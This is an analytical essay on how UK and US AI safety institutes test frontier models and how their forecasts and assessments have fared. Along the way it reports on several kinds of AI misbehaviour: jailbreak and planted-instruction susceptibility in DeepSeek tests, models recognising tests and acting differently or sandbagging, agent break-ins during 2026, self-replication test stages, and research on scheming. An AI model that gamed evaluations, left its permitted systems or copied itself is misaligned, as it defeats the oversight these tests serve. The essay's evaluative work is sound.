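CIA analysts in 1948 had to infer the state of the Soviet bomb from shipments of calcium, whereas an AI institute with access to a model can give it a task and observe what it does. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the American centre, covering knowledge that could be put to useful or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 per cent. The models usually answered a question even when they identified that it might have a harmful use.

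Results like these should make an institute less deferential, because other people can repeat the test. The institute also makes many forecasts that people can soon check. In May 2026 the British institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Anyone who expects that trend to continue will know within months whether they were right, and by Latham's reasoning, people are less likely to distort their forecasts when they could soon be found out.

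This protection depends on the American centre publishing its assessments, so that outsiders can compare them with what the models later do. In November the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

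Tests can also mislead in both directions. A model that has already seen the questions, or that finds a forbidden shortcut, will look more capable than it is. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the British institute's research suggests such cheating could become harder to detect as models improve. A model that recognises a test might instead behave better than it would in ordinary use, leading testers to underestimate the danger. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents, points out that older methods look only at the result. A tester who sees that an agent has booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made on the way.

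The old distinction between capability and intention therefore also applies to AI models. If a model breaks into a test network, it is clearly able to do so. It is harder to establish whether it would break into a real one without being asked, especially if it would do so rarely. Suppose an agent leaves the systems it is allowed to use once in every 1,000 runs. There would be about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no breaches in 300 test runs. If customers ran the agent 100,000 times a day, they could expect about 100 breaches daily. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognised tests and behaved better in them would be even harder to catch.

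AI institutes most resemble intelligence agencies when they assess the gravest harms. Surprise attacks are rare, but historians can count them. No AI system has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so there is no base rate. The British directors wrote in their November letter that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Judgements that use "could" are hard to score, as Miller found with the proliferation forecasts. An institute's figures on cyber tasks can be checked within months, but a judgement about losing control of AI may go unchecked for years, which leaves more room for the prime minister's or president's beliefs to influence it.

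## In which direction have AI institutes' judgements been wrong so far?

In the clearest error so far, an AI institute underestimated how fast AI was improving. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By spring 2026 new models had far exceeded that pace. A critic accuses the American institute, CAISI (now CAISSI), of the opposite error, exaggerating the dangers of Chinese models.

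A fair count should include only judgements with a date and a known outcome, including those that proved right. It should also separate forecasts from test results. A forecast is wrong if models improve faster or more slowly than predicted. A test result describes what a model did on a particular day, so it is wrong if the test measured the model inaccurately, not if a better model appears later. Establishing that a test was inaccurate usually takes further testing.

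### The eight-month doubling time

The British institute runs each model on a set of tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

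In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it calculated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied.

If a horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon, counting from the end of September 2025.

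| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the end of April 2026 | 29 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Horizon reaches 8 hours | End of 2028 | Late summer 2027 |

The institute's tasks were too short to measure the new models' limits, so it could not give a precise horizon for them. But six of the tasks take an expert more than eight hours, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview had completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 had done the same with five. Six tasks are a small sample, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on either trend line. Even so, a starting point of 32 minutes instead of 16 would make each date in the bottom row only one doubling time earlier, moving them to spring 2028 or spring 2027.

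### Was it a forecast?

The institute did not present either figure as a forecast. It called its curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", so the dates in the table are an outsider's extrapolation. Scoring them is still reasonable, because the institute says it tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare, and governments can prepare only for the future.

The November figure also came with a qualification that was easy to miss. The body of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described eight months as "an estimated upper bound", meaning that the true doubling time was probably shorter. The report's executive summary left this out, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* listed "roughly doubling every eight months" among its headline findings. An official who read only the summary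 would have mistaken the slowest plausible pace for the most likely one. The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would build its first bomb, by contrast, gave both an earliest date and a most probable one.

The two estimates also cover different periods. The December report describes growth from early 2023 to mid-2025, whereas the 4.7-month figure covers growth since late 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason step by step. If progress sped up then, each figure could be accurate for its own period, and the mistake would be using the December report's figure to plan for 2026.

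Two revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of a lean. If the institute were equally likely to guess too fast or too slow, it would guess too slow twice in a row one time in four. The two errors are also not independent, because anyone who assumes a constant rate of growth will guess too slow every time if growth keeps speeding up. American analysts made the same kind of mistake in the 1960s, when they repeatedly raised their forecasts of Soviet missiles but never by enough. About five independent guesses in a row that were all too slow, which would happen by chance one time in 32, would be fairly convincing evidence of a lean.

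The institute nearly halved its estimate within three months, so it was not complacent. But it made the February calculation internally, so a bank that consulted the December report in March would have relied on a figure the institute had already replaced.

### Forecasters outside government

Experts who don't answer to a minister have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, says recent results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress in AI. Because independent experts also make this error, an institute's budget or client cannot explain it, and the difficulty of predicting an accelerating technology is a better explanation for the eight-month figure.

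The comparison is limited because the experts were forecasting, while the institute was describing a trend. Progress on benchmarks is also a poor guide to harm, since an expert might underestimate how capable next year's models will be and still overestimate the damage they will cause.

Results from another outside group also support the institute's revised figure. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons on software tasks, and UK AISI calculates from METR's results that these time horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The institute's own figure was also fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

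### Why tests tend to understate ability

Tests tend to underestimate what models can do. Completing a task shows that a model is able to do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more time or better tools.

UK AISI deliberately sets a limit of this kind when it estimates time horizons. It allows each model 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. This makes old and new models comparable, but UK AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the new ones can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger attack simulations, and thinks that performance would still improve with more.

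Better tools also improve a model's results. According to the UK AISI report of December 2025, its staff spent two weeks improving the software through which one model worked, and this raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens as before to reach a success rate of 25 per cent. Criminals or a foreign intelligence service could spend much longer than two weeks on such improvements.

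The same tests may overstate what a model could do to a real company, because the institute's simulated networks have no defenders and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. In December the institute reported that models still struggled with attacks that require success at several stages. By May, Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's simulated attacks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. The December statement was accurate about the models of 2025 but quickly went out of date. The later result does not establish that Mythos Preview could defeat an alert security team.

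### The charge that CAISI exaggerated

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that an agent based on DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in its work as one based on a leading American model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) treated the evaluation as a warning.

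Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a "political hit piece". Hartford makes uncensored AI models, so he has an interest in defending models with weak safeguards. He argues that CAISI found no spyware or hidden backdoors, and that anyone can run DeepSeek's models on a private computer without sending data to China. He also says that CAISI should have tested other open models, which tend to have weaker safeguards wherever they come from, and that outsiders cannot check results from private tests.

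Hartford does not dispute that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak, so his complaint is that the threat was exaggerated, not that the test result was false. His point about comparisons is partly wrong, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open. But NIST did not specify in its summary which American models were in each security comparison, which a company choosing between two open models would want to know.

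Some tests should be kept private because companies can train a model on published questions, or report only the tests on which it does well. CAISI (2026) examined a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI had committed beforehand to its own set of tests, some of them private, and found the model closer to American models from eight months earlier. Private tests can therefore correct an exaggerated claim, although the public has to trust the tester.

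The strongest language came from Lutnick, the commerce secretary and CAISI's client, who said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation covered three models from one company, which is too little evidence for a verdict on all foreign AI. Like the Cold War alarms that began with politicians, the remark is better evidence of the politician's judgement than of the analysts'.

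CAISI's later work does not seem biased against Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model resisted every publicly known hijacking attack it tried. The model also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and it never refused to help develop working attacks on software.

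Some politicians think such tests miss part of the danger. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, CAISI has understated the risk. But this claim is hard to test, since a good result from an ordinary evaluation would not count against it.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

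CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind is easier to compare with later evidence. To make it, CAISI treated models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It gave each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumed that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It chose the values that best fitted the results, then checked when American models of similar ability had come out. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. It would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

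In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in a public ranking for designing web pages and apps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the eight-month gap estimated by CAISI might have collapsed. If so, the estimate would have falsely reassured Washington.

A week later, UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. When testers gave the models 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The test does not refute Axios's claim about general ability, because Kimi K3 may have caught up in web design but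 not in cyber attacks.

Other estimates of the gap appeared later in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports figures from Mozilla and the research group Epoch AI. Several of the estimates below are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are now mostly Chinese. The lags for GLM-5.2 are calculated from release dates.

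| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, by November 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

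CAISI's estimate of eight months is the longest lag in the table. The gap seems to have narrowed for a time. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured it at 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025. By late November, Tom's Hardware wrote that it might widen again to nine months, because Chinese companies were finding it harder to get advanced chips and to train their models on the output of American ones. CAISI's estimate thus looks roughly right, or slightly too reassuring. The AI Security Institute had reported a gap of four to eight months in December 2025, using other people's data, and that range has held up well.

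### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Both institutes sometimes test American models with their safeguards partly switched off. An institute that presented such results as typical would exaggerate what an ordinary customer could do with the model.

The reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 avoid this mistake by explaining that testers ran the American models without their companies' filters to measure the models' full ability, and that the public versions have those filters. For GLM-5.2, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on when it compared how well each model refused dangerous requests.

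Switching off the filters may still give a misleading idea of which model is more dangerous. It raises the American scores, which makes a Chinese model look weaker. But a criminal would have to get past the American model's filters, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test, so the weaker model could be more useful to some criminals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI did not test such altered versions and says its misuse results are a lower bound.

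### Self-replication

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also examined whether models could copy themselves across the internet without permission, and found them "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The institute's tests cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), obtaining computing power, copying itself to new machines and staying there. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at the later stages.

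The break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 do not contradict the December statement. The statement concerned the models of 2025, and the report warned that future models might behave differently. The companies that disclosed the break-ins also did not report that any model had copied its own weights to a new machine and kept running there.

The incidents make the statement less reassuring. The agents broke into computers, which is one way to obtain computing power, and they did so outside the controlled settings that most of the institute's evidence came from. The incidents provide less evidence about copying and staying hidden, where the models of 2025 were weakest.

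"Unlikely" is also vague when a model could try repeatedly, so an institute should say whether it means one attempt or many. Suppose a model had a 60 per cent chance at each of the four stages. It would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time, but in ten independent attempts it would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The 60 per cent figure is invented, and probably too high for the later stages in 2025.

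### Researchers who warned against alarm

Some of the institute's own staff have argued that researchers were too quick to see danger. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examine research on "scheming", in which an AI system would covertly pursue goals its makers did not intend. They compare it with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could master human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same faults.

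The paper makes no forecast, so later events cannot prove it right or wrong. An agent that breaks into a computer during a test may be scheming, or it may be pursuing its assigned task in an unexpected way. Telling these apart requires the careful experiments that Summerfield and colleagues want. The paper is still evidence that an AI institute will not always promote the most frightening interpretation, even when the danger in question, scheming, is one that could justify its budget.

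The institute also reported a reassuring result about its own tests in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model had deliberately done badly. It found no model reasoning openly about doing so, though a few identified that they were being tested and acted differently. The institute acknowledged that its methods might miss a model that hid its reasoning. If the result turns out to be wrong, the institute will have erred towards reassurance.

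### The assessments nobody can score

The American record has a large gap because officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments. By August, according to the Associated Press, Congress was asking why the reports had stopped.

The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, came out in July, after the order, but they included American models mainly for comparison. Outsiders can therefore no longer check CAISI's judgements of American models, which it has most reason to be reassuring about.
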